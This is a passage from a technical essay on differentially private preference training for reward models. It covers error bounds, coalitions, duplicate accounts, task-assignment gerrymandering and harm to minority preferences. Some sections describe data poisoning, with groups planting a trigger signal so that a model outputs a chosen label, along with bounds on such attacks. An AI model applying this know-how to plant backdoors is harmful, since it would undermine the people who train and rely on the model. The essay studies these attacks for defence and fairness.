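Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on AUP-RLHF's error and a lower bound on the error of any method that satisfies annotator-level label DP. If we ignore constants and logarithms and assume that the least-covered direction gets about 1/d of the coverage, the ordinary statistical error is d/√(nm). The errors due to privacy are:

- randomised response: d√m/(ε√n)
- AUP-RLHF: d√d/(εn√m)
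- lower bound for any method: √d/(εn√m)

Suppose 1,000 annotators label 100 comparisons each, the reward model has 100 features and ε is 0.1. The last column of the table shows how many annotators the developer would need with privacy to match the accuracy of 1,000 annotators without it.

| | Privacy error relative to ordinary error | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 1,000 | 1 billion |
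| AUP-RLHF | 3.2 | 5,500 |
| Lower bound | 0.03 | 1,060 |

Randomised response is unworkable here, even with the more generous accounting. The other two rows differ by a factor of d, so it is unclear how many more annotators a developer would need. If the lower bound is achievable, a developer could limit everyone's gain from lying to 0.05 with only 6% more annotators. If AUP-RLHF is already close to the best possible, the same limit requires more than five times as many.

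Zhang and colleagues call their upper bound suboptimal and attribute the extra factor to their assumption about coverage. But some evidence suggests that the lower bound is the loose one. Cai, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Score Attack*, prove a stronger lower bound for a family of models that includes the Bradley-Terry formula with linear rewards. Their proof uses a hypothetical attacker who tests whether a record was in the data by checking whether the estimate leans towards it. The estimate has to lean towards the records it came from to be accurate, but privacy limits how far it can lean towards any one of them.

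In Cai and colleagues' setting, the privacy error is at least of order d/(nε), for features whose typical length grows with √d. Rescaled to features of fixed length, as in the analysis of AUP-RLHF, this bound becomes d√d/(nε), which is AUP-RLHF's rate when each person gives one label. The true privacy error in the example is therefore probably closer to 3.2 than to 0.03. This doesn't prove it, because Cai and colleagues consider one record per person and protect the whole record, and a method that protects only labels might do better.

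The figures for AUP-RLHF are also too optimistic for small projects. At these settings, with a δ of 0.00001, the theorem requires more than 5,000 annotators in each of the separate groups. Because of its logarithms, the theorem's formula also sets τ to about 20 times the maximum length of a feature vector, although no gradient can be longer than twice that length. τ would fall below the longest possible gradient only if each person gave roughly 17,000 labels. A developer can choose a smaller τ without weakening the privacy guarantee, but the theorem's accuracy guarantee then no longer applies.

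### Tests on reviews and summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF with two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, at ε = 3 and ε = 8. In one task, the models learned to write positive film reviews from the feedback of 2,500 simulated annotators, who each gave ten comparisons. In the other, they learned to summarise Reddit posts from the feedback of 1,800 annotators, who each gave 50. The reward models were smaller pretrained networks with only the last layer trainable, which is close to the linear model in the theory.

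On film reviews, AUP-RLHF got higher scores from a separate sentiment classifier than randomised response, user-wise DP-SGD and a method based on the group bound, when the trained models had moved equally far from the original. It also did better than these methods on summaries, where GPT-4 compared each trained model with the same model before preference training. With Gemma-2-2B, AUP-RLHF won 39% of these comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8.

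At ε = 3, every private method won less than half the time, so the private feedback made the summaries worse. At ε = 8 it improved them, but an annotator could gain up to 0.999 by lying. No setting tested on summaries both improved the model and seriously limited what an annotator could gain. A project with more annotators might have such a setting, because the privacy error falls quickly as their number rises.

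Zhang and colleagues also compared how much noise the two annotator-level training methods add on the summary data:

| | 5 labels each | 50 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| AUP-RLHF, ε = 1 | 0.366 | 2.429 |
| User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 1.101 | 2.402 |
| AUP-RLHF, ε = 8 | 0.086 | 0.189 |
| User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 0.531 | 0.750 |

They explain that the noise rises from left to right because they held the number of comparisons in each step fixed, so each batch included fewer people when each person gave more labels. At ε = 1, AUP-RLHF has lost its whole advantage by the time each person gives 50 labels, although in theory it should benefit most when people contribute many labels.

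They don't explain how they assigned comparisons to annotators. If they assigned them at random, every simulated annotator would have the same tastes on average, which is the best case for a method that relies on people being alike.

### When annotators differ

Suppose every annotator picks the longer of two responses 60% of the time. After 100 comparisons each, most annotators' observed rates will be between 50% and 70%, and after 10,000 almost all will be between 59% and 61%. But if half of the annotators pick the longer response 80% of the time and the other half 40%, more labels make the difference between the groups clearer, and the spread never falls below that difference. If the developer wants to keep both groups, τ can't be smaller than that difference either.

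The general result in *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) is that the error added by privacy protection falls as 1/√m when each person contributes m examples and everyone's data come from the same distribution. Extra data from each person don't reduce this error at all if people can differ arbitrarily.

Chua and colleagues tested whether real data are similar enough, using GPT-2 models, Enron emails and book summaries. They calculated that, for most settings, removing outliers would need less noise than plain clipping only if τ were below a tenth of the clipping length C, but in their data τ was about as large as C. Judgments of short summaries may vary less than emails do, but nobody has shown that real annotators are similar enough for AUP-RLHF to help.

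A fairly small group with different tastes could stop the training. If 20% of annotators form a distinct cluster, the average annotator is close to only 68% of the batch (0.8² + 0.2²), which is below the threshold in step 2. With a cluster of 5%, the batch would pass that check, but step 3 would then discard all of the cluster's labels.

Dropping outliers also changes the incentives. Someone who exaggerates wildly gets no influence, as the developer wants, but the algorithm can't distinguish them from an honest annotator with unusual tastes. Suppose an annotator strongly prefers cautious answers on every topic and cares most about medical ones. If they answer honestly, the algorithm may discard everything they submit. If they imitate the majority on other topics, they may stay in the batch, and their medical labels will count. They then gain by lying, although the gain is still at most about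 0.05 at ε = 0.1.

That limit on what an annotator can gain by lying holds even when annotators differ, because the privacy proof works for any set of labels. Only the accuracy depends on the assumptions that annotators are similar, that the features are fixed, and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The last two make the loss bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so noisy steps still lead to roughly the right weights. If a developer trains every layer of a neural network instead, the limit still applies, but there is no longer a bound on the error.

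Other methods may handle varied tastes better. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) estimates the population average when people differ both in their typical answers and in how many they give. Under mild assumptions, the extra error due to privacy becomes negligible as the data grow. But an average is much simpler than a reward model, and nobody seems to have extended this result to comparisons.

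### Capping the number of labels

A developer could keep at most b comparisons from each person and protect each comparison at ε/b. By the group privacy bound, the annotator-level privacy parameter is then at most ε. This approach works with any method that protects single comparisons, and it doesn't require people to be alike.

With randomised response and a δ of zero, the best cap is a single label. In the worked example, this cap reduces the error from 1,000 times the ordinary error to 100 times. A developer who adds noise during training has less reason to discard labels, because using more of them increases the signal and the necessary noise at about the same rate. With all 100 labels, the privacy error would be about 32 times the ordinary error, or ten times the figure for AUP-RLHF. AUP-RLHF gains this factor of ten, which is √m, by assuming that annotators are alike. *User-Level Differential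 Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023) describes a similar reduction, by a factor of about √m, in the number of people needed for many other statistical tasks.

Caps matter more when some people contribute far more than others. In the Enron data, the median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. Without a cap, the developer would have to add enough noise to hide all 5,049. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, suggests starting with a cap equal to the median number of examples per person, then adjusting it.

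*Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that a low cap reduces noise but biases the result, because it removes data from the people who contribute most. If a few specialists label most of the medical questions, for instance, a cap would remove mainly medical labels. To enforce any cap, the developer also has to record who gave each label, which conflicts with the usual advice to delete personal identifiers as early as possible.

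Chua and colleagues compared different caps by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text. On the emails at ε = 1, perplexity was 35.7 with a cap of two, 34.3 with five and 35.2 with ten. At ε = 8, a cap of ten was best. Once they had tuned both approaches, capping did almost as well as user-wise DP-SGD, with a perplexity of 33.5 compared with 33.4 on the emails at ε = 1. A cap therefore looks like a sensible first choice for a developer who already has software that protects single comparisons.

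### More annotators or more labels each

Under AUP-RLHF's bound, doubling the number of annotators halves the privacy error, while doubling the labels from each annotator reduces it by 29%. Levy and colleagues conclude that adding new people helps more than collecting extra data from existing ones, regardless of how similar people are.

A developer with a fixed number of labels to collect should therefore spread them across many annotators. Suppose there are 100,000 labels, with ε = 0.1 and 100 features as before. AUP-RLHF's privacy error is 3.2 times the ordinary error with 1,000 annotators, equal to it with 10,000 who give ten labels each, and 0.3 times it with 100,000 who give one each. The ordinary error is the same in all three cases if annotators are alike. If they aren't, a larger group also represents the population better.

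More labels can't fully compensate for having very few people. Levy and colleagues prove that with n people, the error stays above a constant multiple of e^(−εn) even if each person supplies unlimited data. At ε = 0.1, e^(−εn) is 0.37 for ten annotators but only 0.00005 for 100, so this limit matters mainly for small expert panels. Actual methods usually need more people than this limit implies. The method in *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users* (2021) needs about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) people to estimate an average accurately, which is roughly 115 at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, ignoring constants. A developer who relies on a dozen doctors to judge medical answers can't expect both an accurate reward model and a strong limit on what each doctor could gain by lying.

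## What a per-person limit does not cover: coalitions, duplicate accounts and task assignment

Annotator-level DP limits what one person can gain by lying alone. That limit does not cover annotators who agree on their lies beforehand, or one person who poses as several. The party that assigns the work can also steer the result, even when every annotator is honest.

### Annotators who coordinate

Suppose k annotators plan their false labels together. By the group bound, no member can gain more than

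(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1)

where ε is the value per person. The members' average gain has the same limit. In the table, the last column returns to the vote on response styles, where "brief" and "friendly" tie among 1,000 voters. It shows how much "brief" gains in its chance of winning when k of its supporters rank "friendly" last.

| People who lie together | Limit at ε = 0.01 | Limit at ε = 0.1 | Actual gain in the vote, ε = 0.1 |
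|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.46 | above 0.999 | 0.42 |

The protection weakens gradually as the group grows. Pai and Roth contrast this with exactly strategyproof mechanisms, which in general offer no guarantee against collusion. For example, suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value an item at $100, $80 and $30. Nobody can gain by lying alone, but if the $80 bidder agrees to bid nothing, the winner pays $30 instead of $80, and the two can share the $50 saved. Some strategyproof rules do resist coalitions, including a majority vote between two alternatives, as Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*.

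At ε = 0.01, a person who lies alone can gain at most 0.005, but if ten people coordinate their lies, each can gain up to 0.05. However, a member who secretly answers honestly loses at most 0.005, so self-interest does little to hold the group together. The group needs loyalty, payment or some way to check what members submit.

Poor coordination also weakens a group, whereas the group bound assumes perfect coordination. In experiments on groups that alter their training data together, *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that enough noise in members' coordination could cut a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. In some cases, a group twice as large but with four times the noise did worse than the smaller one.

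A developer who expects coalitions of up to k people can divide ε by k, so that the limit meant for one person applies to the whole group. This works when k is fixed, but not when it is a fixed share of the voters. To limit any 1% of n voters to a gain of 0.05, ε must be about 10/n. In the three-style vote, the accuracy theorem then guarantees, with 95% probability, only that the winner's score falls short of the best score by at most 82% of the full scale. Adding voters doesn't improve this guarantee, because the coalition grows in proportion.

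Coalitions can do other damage. For example, a fifth of the annotators could stop AUP-RLHF's training by agreeing to label in the same unusual way.

The allowance δ grows for a group just as it does for one person's many labels. For k people, the total is

δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

*Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives a simpler upper limit on the total, e^(kε) × δ/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, the total itself is 0.0017 for 100 people, which is small compared with the gain of 0.46 that e^(kε) alone allows. For 500 people the total is 0.15, but e^(kε) alone already allows a gain of 0.99. When kε = 1, the total is about 1.7δ/ε, so δ should be far smaller than ε.

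These formulas apply to every private algorithm, so they may overstate a group's influence on a particular one. *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2025) derives tight bounds for groups under DP-SGD.

### Users who organise to change a model

People sometimes coordinate changes to their data for reasons they would defend in public. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of job applicants who all insert the same formatting tag into their CVs so that an automated skills classifier learns to associate the tag with "Python Developer". The paper calls this algorithmic collective action and studies how a firm's use of DP-SGD in training affects it.

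In their theoretical model, a group controls some share of the training data and wants the model's weights to reach a target. It sees the current model at every step and adapts its data so that the average clipped gradient moves the weights towards that target. With probability at least 1 − p, the remaining distance after T steps is at most

(1 − ηB)^T × D₀ + (σC/b) × Γ × (√d + √(2 ln(1/p)))

D₀ is the starting distance, η is the learning rate and B is the strength of the group's pull, which grows with its share of the data. σ is the noise level, C is the clipping length, b is the number of examples in the smallest batch and d is the number of weights in the model. Γ is (1 − (1 − ηB)^T)/B.

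The contraction term, (1 − ηB)^T × D₀, shrinks with every step. If ηB is 0.01, 300 steps leave about 5% of the original distance, or 0.2% if the group has twice the pull. The rest of the formula is the privacy penalty, the distance that noise can add, which is proportional to σ. Over a long training run, doubling the group's pull halves this penalty. A smaller clipping length C weakens the group's pull but also reduces the noise.

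The theorem gives only a lower bound on the group's success, so it can't prove that more noise makes the group do worse. The evidence for this effect comes from experiments on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), CVs labelled with IT skills, and records of whether bank customers accepted an offer. The group planted a signal in its share of the data, such as an altered patch of pixels or an extra symbol in the text, and gave all those examples a label of its choice. Its success was measured by how often the trained model gave that label to new examples with the signal.

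Solanki and colleagues tested values of ε from 1 to 15, as well as training without privacy. In a thesis on this work, *Algorithmic Collective Action under Differential Privacy*, Solanki (2025) describes training more than 1,000 models for each dataset and signal, with the group controlling up to 51% of the data. On all four datasets, the group needed a larger share of the data for near-perfect success when ε was smaller. In an early poster, *Algorithmic Collective Action Directed at Fair and Private Learning Algorithms*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues report that the group needed only about 0.1% of the data for near-perfect success on MNIST without privacy.

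The group bound can't explain this resistance. A group that controls 10% of 50,000 images can change 5,000 examples, and at ε = 1 the bound allows that many changes to have practically any effect. The resistance comes from how clipping and noise affect training, so it may vary with the signal and the model.

It also lowers the firm's accuracy on ordinary test data, as the next table shows with the clipping length set to the median length of the gradients.

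| Dataset | Without privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| CVs | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank customers | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude from the MNIST and bank results that a firm can't use privacy to prevent a collective from having significant influence without making its own model uncompetitive. On those two datasets, setting ε = 1 lowers the model's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but large enough groups still succeed. Stopping them would take more noise, and the CIFAR-10 results show that noise can greatly reduce accuracy.

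These experiments let the group change inputs as well as labels. A contractor who chooses between two ready-made responses can't plant a signal in the inputs, but users who rate answers to their own prompts might be able to. Solanki and colleagues do not determine whether collectives would have more influence through preference data or data from other stages of training.

### Protection or pretext

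Solanki and colleagues worry that firms could adopt differential privacy as a pretext for weakening organised users. They found no specific evidence of this, but they cite the use of privacy law to withhold workplace data from workers' representatives during collective bargaining. They also argue that privacy could help a collective, because people may be more willing to join if the firm is less able to identify them. In their simplified model, a collective can therefore prefer a moderate ε to a very large one.

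The same resistance helps a firm under attack. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, consider an attacker who alters k training items to bring a model closer to a harmful target. Let J be the expected gap between the model and the target before the attack, measured as a non-negative number. Under pure differential privacy, the attack can't reduce the gap below e^(−kε) × J. To divide it by τ, the attacker must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε items. A tenfold reduction takes at least 24 items at ε = 0.1 and 231 at ε = 0.01.

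A positive δ weakens this protection. Under pure differential privacy, no number of changes can bring a positive cost down to zero. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem no longer rules out a drop from the maximum cost to zero once the attacker has changed 93 items.

The limits apply equally to saboteurs and to a trade union. A developer who relies on them to guard against attackers also makes it harder for users with a legitimate complaint to change the model through their data, and so has more reason to give those users another way to raise it.

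### One person with several accounts

A developer can usually see only accounts, not the people behind them. If the privacy guarantee protects each account, one person with 100 accounts is equivalent to a coalition of 100 people, with no risk that a member will break the agreement. At ε = 0.01 per account, the limit on that person's gain is 0.46 rather than 0.005. Capping the labels per account doesn't help, because the person can open another account for each new batch.

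Extra accounts also affect which definition of neighbouring datasets the developer should use. A definition based on replacing one entry with another suits an annotator who lies, but it applies only to datasets of equal size. Opening new accounts enlarges the dataset, so the developer needs a guarantee that covers adding or removing an entry.

Exact strategyproofness offers little protection against duplicate accounts. Conitzer and Yokoo consider an election in which one voter prefers A and two prefer B. Majority voting is strategyproof, but A's supporter can make A win by registering two more times and voting three times. In a rating system, someone with enough accounts can set the average or median rating to almost anything.

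Some rules remove the incentive to open extra accounts, but under them the votes have almost no effect on the outcome. For two alternatives, the best such rule essentially chooses a winner only if the vote is unanimous and tosses a coin otherwise. If 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time. For more alternatives, Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* considers rules that treat all alternatives alike and never reward casting extra votes or staying away. Such a rule may pick a winner entirely at random some or all of the time. Otherwise, it must draw two alternatives at random and apply the unanimity rule to them.

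Differential privacy can work with weaker identity checks than these rules would suggest. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that available checks can stop someone from getting a huge number of accounts but often not a few, and a few may be enough to swing a vote. With ε = 0.01 per account, five accounts raise the limit on a person's gain to only 0.025. A developer who pays contractors and verifies their identities can probably keep the number of accounts per person that low. A public feedback button open to anyone with a free account is much harder to protect.

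### Honest judgments, chosen strategically

Whoever assigns the labeling tasks can steer a reward model even when every label is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies the influence of this party, which it calls the collector. Suppose Alice is more likely than Bob to label health answers unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to label political answers unsafe. Alice is due to judge a political answer and Bob a health answer. If the collector swaps their tasks, both answers become more likely to be labeled unsafe, although Alice and Bob still judge one answer each and do so honestly.

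In the experiments, the collector knows people's past judgments and the content of the new items, but not how anyone will judge them. The number of items per person and the number of people per item are fixed. In the text experiments, the demographic mix of each item's judges is fixed too. Within these rules, the collector assigns people to items so that the total predicted score is as high or as low as possible. A scoring model then trains on the average of the real judgments for each item, with no information about who gave them.

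Liu and colleagues used existing datasets in which each person had judged many items, and revealed only the judgments included in the assignment. The text data came from DICES, which records people's views on the safety of chatbot replies. The table shows how much an upward assignment changed the share of new replies that the model flagged as unsafe, compared with the average of six assignments made without using any judgments.

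| DICES design | People | Replies judged by each | Change in share flagged (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Second split | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Smaller design, second dataset | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger design, second dataset | 144 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first split is an outlier, and the result for the larger design isn't reliable. When Liu and colleagues compared that design with their original two reference assignments instead of the later six, the change was −5.5 points. With so few judges per item, even assignments made without using the judgments can produce noticeably different models.

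A second experiment gave steadier results. Forty-eight people each rated the hazards in 18 of 288 road videos, with three people per video. Upward assignment raised the model's scores for new videos by 3.6 points out of 100 and the share of videos it flagged as highly hazardous by 12.5 percentage points. Downward assignment lowered the scores by 3.5 points and the share by 9.5 percentage points.

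The collector's power came from knowing which people react strongly to which content. Knowing that someone is strict in general doesn't help, because that person judges the same number of items under every assignment. When Liu and colleagues kept each person's history but shuffled which videos their unusual ratings belonged to, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to about zero.

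They also prove that assignment can in principle reverse a majority. In the smallest case of their theorem, 27 people rank three alternatives, and a vote by all of them on any pair would split 15 to 12. Each person compares only one pair, so every pair gets nine honest answers. A collector who knows the rankings can choose who answers which question so that any pair comes out either 7 to 2 in favour of the true majority or 6 to 3 against it. The collector can also create a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

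### Why limiting each annotator doesn't limit the collector

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one person's contribution, but a collector can change many people's contributions at once. In the first DICES split, somebody would have to flip 94 or 95 of the 312 labels to produce the same training data by falsifying them. If ε were 0.01 per label, the group bound for 94 flips would allow a shift of 0.44. With annotator-level protection at ε = 0.1, a reassignment that affected all 104 people could cause a shift of more than 0.999. These limits also get weaker as the project grows, because the collector has more labels to move.

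Annotator-level DP may even make the collector's job easier. To limit each person's total influence, the developer has to record who gave each label, which creates the linked histories that a strategic collector needs. In the road experiment, the gap between the upward and downward models grew from 2.3 points with 16 linked ratings per person to 7.0 points with 288.

Assigning tasks based on past judgments also gives annotators a new way to gain by lying. An annotator who cares about medical answers might mislabel earlier items to be chosen for medical ones later. Private training limits how much their labels affect the model when assignments are fixed, but not how much their past labels affect which tasks they get, so the usual bound on gains would cover only part of their influence.

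Assigning tasks by a rule that ignores judgments removes both opportunities. In the road experiment, when such a rule fixed only half of the assignments and the collector chose the rest, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8 with one type of neural network and from 9.0 to 3.5 with another. Everyone still rated the same number of videos. Liu and colleagues also tried requiring each person to judge set numbers of items from groups with similar content. This narrowed the gap for videos but showed no clear benefit for chatbot replies.

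## What happens to minority preferences

A training method receives annotators' labels but not their reasons. In the vote on response styles, suppose 50 supporters of "brief" rank "friendly" last. At ε = 0.1, this raises the chance that "brief" wins from 0.50 to about 0.78, whether the 50 are lying or really dislike a friendly tone. Any limit on how much k coordinated liars can change the result therefore also applies to k honest people with an unusual preference.

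### How large a group must be to matter

Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators want a model to answer religious questions more cautiously than the other 950 do. If the 50 agreed with the majority instead, the dataset would differ in 50 people's contributions, so the group bound applies. With an annotator-level ε of 0.01, the 50 can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 0.24, and at ε = 0.1 by at most about 0.99. The limit is stricter for unlikely outcomes. If the model had a 5% chance of becoming more cautious without their dissenting labels, those labels could raise it to at most about 8.2% at ε = 0.01.

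A group of k people can shift any probability by at most about kε/2, so groups much smaller than 1/ε have little effect. At ε = 0.01, five people can shift any probability by at most 0.025, however strongly they feel and however many comparisons they label.

The choice of ε sets a minimum size for a group to have a given effect on the outcome. A group of k people can shift a probability by 0.9 only if kε is at least ln 19, or about 2.9.

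| Size of the group | Smallest ε at which it could shift a probability by 0.9 | Most that one person could then gain by lying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.0029 | 0.0015 |

These figures depend on the number of people in the group, not their share of the total. A 5% minority has 50 members in a project with 1,000 annotators and 5,000 in one with 100,000. A large project can therefore strictly limit the influence of each liar and still allow a 5% minority to affect the result. A coalition of 5,000 liars could have the same effect, but somebody would have to recruit and instruct them, whereas people who honestly share a preference don't need to coordinate.

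A group may have far less influence than the group bound allows, though. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, point out that such bounds are too weak to explain the losses that minorities suffer in practice. Many experiments use an ε of about 5 per example. At that value, the bound lets two examples shift a probability by 0.9999, yet private training can still serve a group with hundreds of examples badly, so the explanation has to come from how the training works.

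### How noise weakens a small group's signal

Suppose a developer asks a group of n people which of two replies is better, and adds Laplace noise to the share q who choose the first. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, compares this noise with the ordinary sampling error, which comes from asking a limited number of people:

noise / sampling error ≈ √2 / (ε × √n × √(q(1 − q)))

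The ratio of privacy noise to sampling error falls as the group grows. With ε = 0.1 and an evenly divided group, the sampling error for a minority of 50 people is about 7 percentage points and the noise is about 28. For a majority of 950, the sampling error is 1.6 points and the noise is 1.5. The same privacy guarantee makes the minority's answer almost impossible to determine, but adds only about as much error to the majority's answer as sampling does.

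A reward model doesn't estimate each group's view separately, but noise still has a larger relative effect on features that matter mainly to a small group. DP-SGD adds equally strong noise to every weight. If only 50 people care about the subject a weight affects, their combined influence on it is about a nineteenth of what 950 people with equally strong views could have.

At ε = 1, correcting for the labels flipped by randomised response multiplies the sampling error by 2.2 for a group of any size. The small group's error rises from 7 points to 15, and the large group's from 1.6 to 3.5. The small group's estimate remains less reliable only because its sampling error was larger to begin with.

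### How clipping favours the majority

Clipping can push the result towards the majority however much data there is, whereas noise is zero on average, so more data can overcome it. Suppose feedback from 95 of 100 people produces gradients that move a model weight up with strength 1, and feedback from the other five produces gradients that move it down with strength 4. The average is 0.75 upwards. If the developer clips every gradient to length 1, only the five people's gradients shrink, by three quarters, and the average rises to 0.90.

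Minority votes tend to produce larger gradients because a model that mostly fits the majority makes larger errors on everyone else. Suppose again that 70% of annotators prefer a and 30% prefer b. Each vote pulls the model towards the chosen response, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to the other one. Without clipping, the model settles at a 30% chance for b. When a leads, each vote for b is stronger than each vote for a, so clipping shortens the votes for b first. When it does, the model settles at a chance below 30% for b.

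| Clipping length | Fitted lead of a over b | Predicted chance that an annotator prefers b |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.85 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 4% |

If β = 1 and the original model gives both responses equally often, the last column is also how often the trained policy outputs b. The distortion remains even with a million annotators. A developer can avoid it by choosing a longer clipping length, but the noise grows in proportion to that length.

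The clipping length is hard to choose automatically. Adaptive clipping adjusts it during training so that a chosen fraction of gradients exceeds it. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues show how this can fail when estimating the average of a set of numbers, of which 60% are near 0 and 40% near 1. The correct answer is 0.4. Once the estimate gets close to 0, the majority's gradients become small and only the minority's 40% exceed the clipping length. The target is 50%, so the algorithm keeps shortening the length until every gradient is clipped to the same tiny size. The majority then outweighs the minority, and the estimate ends at 0, the median.

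Clipping isn't an unavoidable part of private training. Cho and Sun's method never shortens a gradient, so minorities have to contend only with noise.

### Evidence from classifiers

Nobody seems to have measured how differential privacy changes a reward model's accuracy on minority preferences. Cho and Sun, Zhang and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues all tested private training on preference data, but they report results for all annotators together. The available evidence comes from classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and from synthetic data.

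*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) first showed that DP-SGD reduces accuracy much more for underrepresented groups than for others. For example, a model that guessed gender from photographs was already less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and training it with DP-SGD widened the gap.

In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues review later studies that found the same effect with small imbalances between groups and with weak privacy guarantees. The effect can even harm the larger group if that group's data are harder to fit. But de Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of the damage arose because earlier researchers had carelessly reused settings, such as the learning rate, from models trained without privacy.

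Demelius and colleagues tested this claim on six datasets at ε = 5. They first trained the private model with the best settings for the non-private one, except for the clipping length, and then searched for settings that suited private training.

| Dataset and task | Groups compared | Did privacy widen the accuracy gap? | Did tuning narrow it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income | Men and women | Yes | Yes, in part |
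| LSAC: bar exam result | Men and women | No | Yes |
| Compas: re-arrest | Men and women | Yes | Yes, fully |
| ACSEmployment: employment | People with and without difficulty seeing | No | No |
| CelebA: gender from photographs | People with and without glasses | Yes | No |
| MNIST: handwritten digits | The digit 8, with 90% of its examples removed, and the digit 2 | Yes | No |

Privacy therefore widened the accuracy gap on four of the six datasets, and tuning fully removed its effect on only one of them. The effect also depends on the measure. On the employment data, privacy did not change the accuracy gap but widened the gap in how well the model ranked people. Watson reproduces an experiment by Pannekoek and Spigler on the Adult data in which a neural network at ε = 0.1 lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions rose only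 from 0.131 to 0.136.

A small gap can be a bad sign, because very strong noise makes a model equally useless to everybody. Qi and colleagues saw a related effect in models trained to reproduce the range of answers that people in different countries give to survey questions. With weak privacy guarantees, the models' top answer had an average probability of 0.75, although the target was 0.58. With strong guarantees, the average fell below 0.51. Less popular answers therefore got more probability, but the models' answers matched people's answers less closely overall, so the extra probability didn't necessarily go to the views that minorities hold.

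### Rare examples and synthetic records

An unusual example can have more individual influence than a typical one, even though its group has little influence overall. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) measured individual influence by auditing, which means training many models with and without one planted example and checking how reliably the two sets can be told apart. This gives an estimate of how large ε must be for that example.

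The images in the audit showed even and odd digits, with 75% of each class in its usual colour and 25% in the other. The audit gave an ε of 1.145 for an example in the rarer colour and 0.043 for one in the usual colour. Adding the rarer example multiplied the probability of some observable result by about 3.1, compared with 1.04 for the common one. This makes sense because a model can learn a common pattern from thousands of other examples but has few other sources for a rare one. An annotator who fakes a rare opinion may likewise have more actual influence than one who fakes a common opinion, although the formal limit is the same for both.

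Methods that try to reduce this influence can remove the minority. Modi and colleagues added a filter that discards examples with outlying scores during training. When 99.5% of each class had the usual colour, the filter removed every example in the rarer colour and only about 1% of the rest. When the usual colour's share was 75%, it removed 3% to 4% of the rarer examples and about 1% of the others. AUP-RLHF removes outlying annotators, so it carries the same risk.

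Researchers can use synthetic data to separate the effect of privacy from that of group size. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) built artificial versions of nearly 490,000 American census records, which contained about ten times as many white people as black people. They measured error as the share of records that would have to change for the artificial data to match the real data on a pair of attributes, averaged over all pairs. Without privacy protection, their most accurate method, AIM, had an error of 3.2% for white men and 12.0% for black men. At ε = 1, the errors were 2.9% and 8.6%.

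This gap existed even without privacy, because the method learned one set of relationships for everybody, and these fitted the larger group better. But Andrey and colleagues found in artificial tests, where they controlled the groups, that privacy could add a disadvantage. At ε = 1, AIM did worse on the group with more complicated patterns even when the two groups were equally large, while its non-private version did equally well on both.

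How far these findings apply to reward models depends on what the minority disagrees about. A classifier can often serve both the majority and the minority because the input shows which group it belongs to. For example, a photograph shows whether a person wears glasses. If a minority's preferences concern separate prompts, such as questions in its own language, a reward model is in a similar position, and the evidence from classifiers is a reasonable guide. But when annotators disagree about the same two responses, no single score can satisfy both sides, and ordinary RLHF has this problem even without added noise.

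### What ordinary RLHF already does to minorities

*MixDPO* (2026) reports results for a small Llama model trained with DPO, without any privacy protection, on real annotators' preferences from two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. It measured how strongly the model favoured the responses that annotators chose over those they rejected. Education groups with fewer comparisons tended to get weaker results than the average on both datasets. The overall average hid this because it weighted each comparison equally and these groups supplied few.

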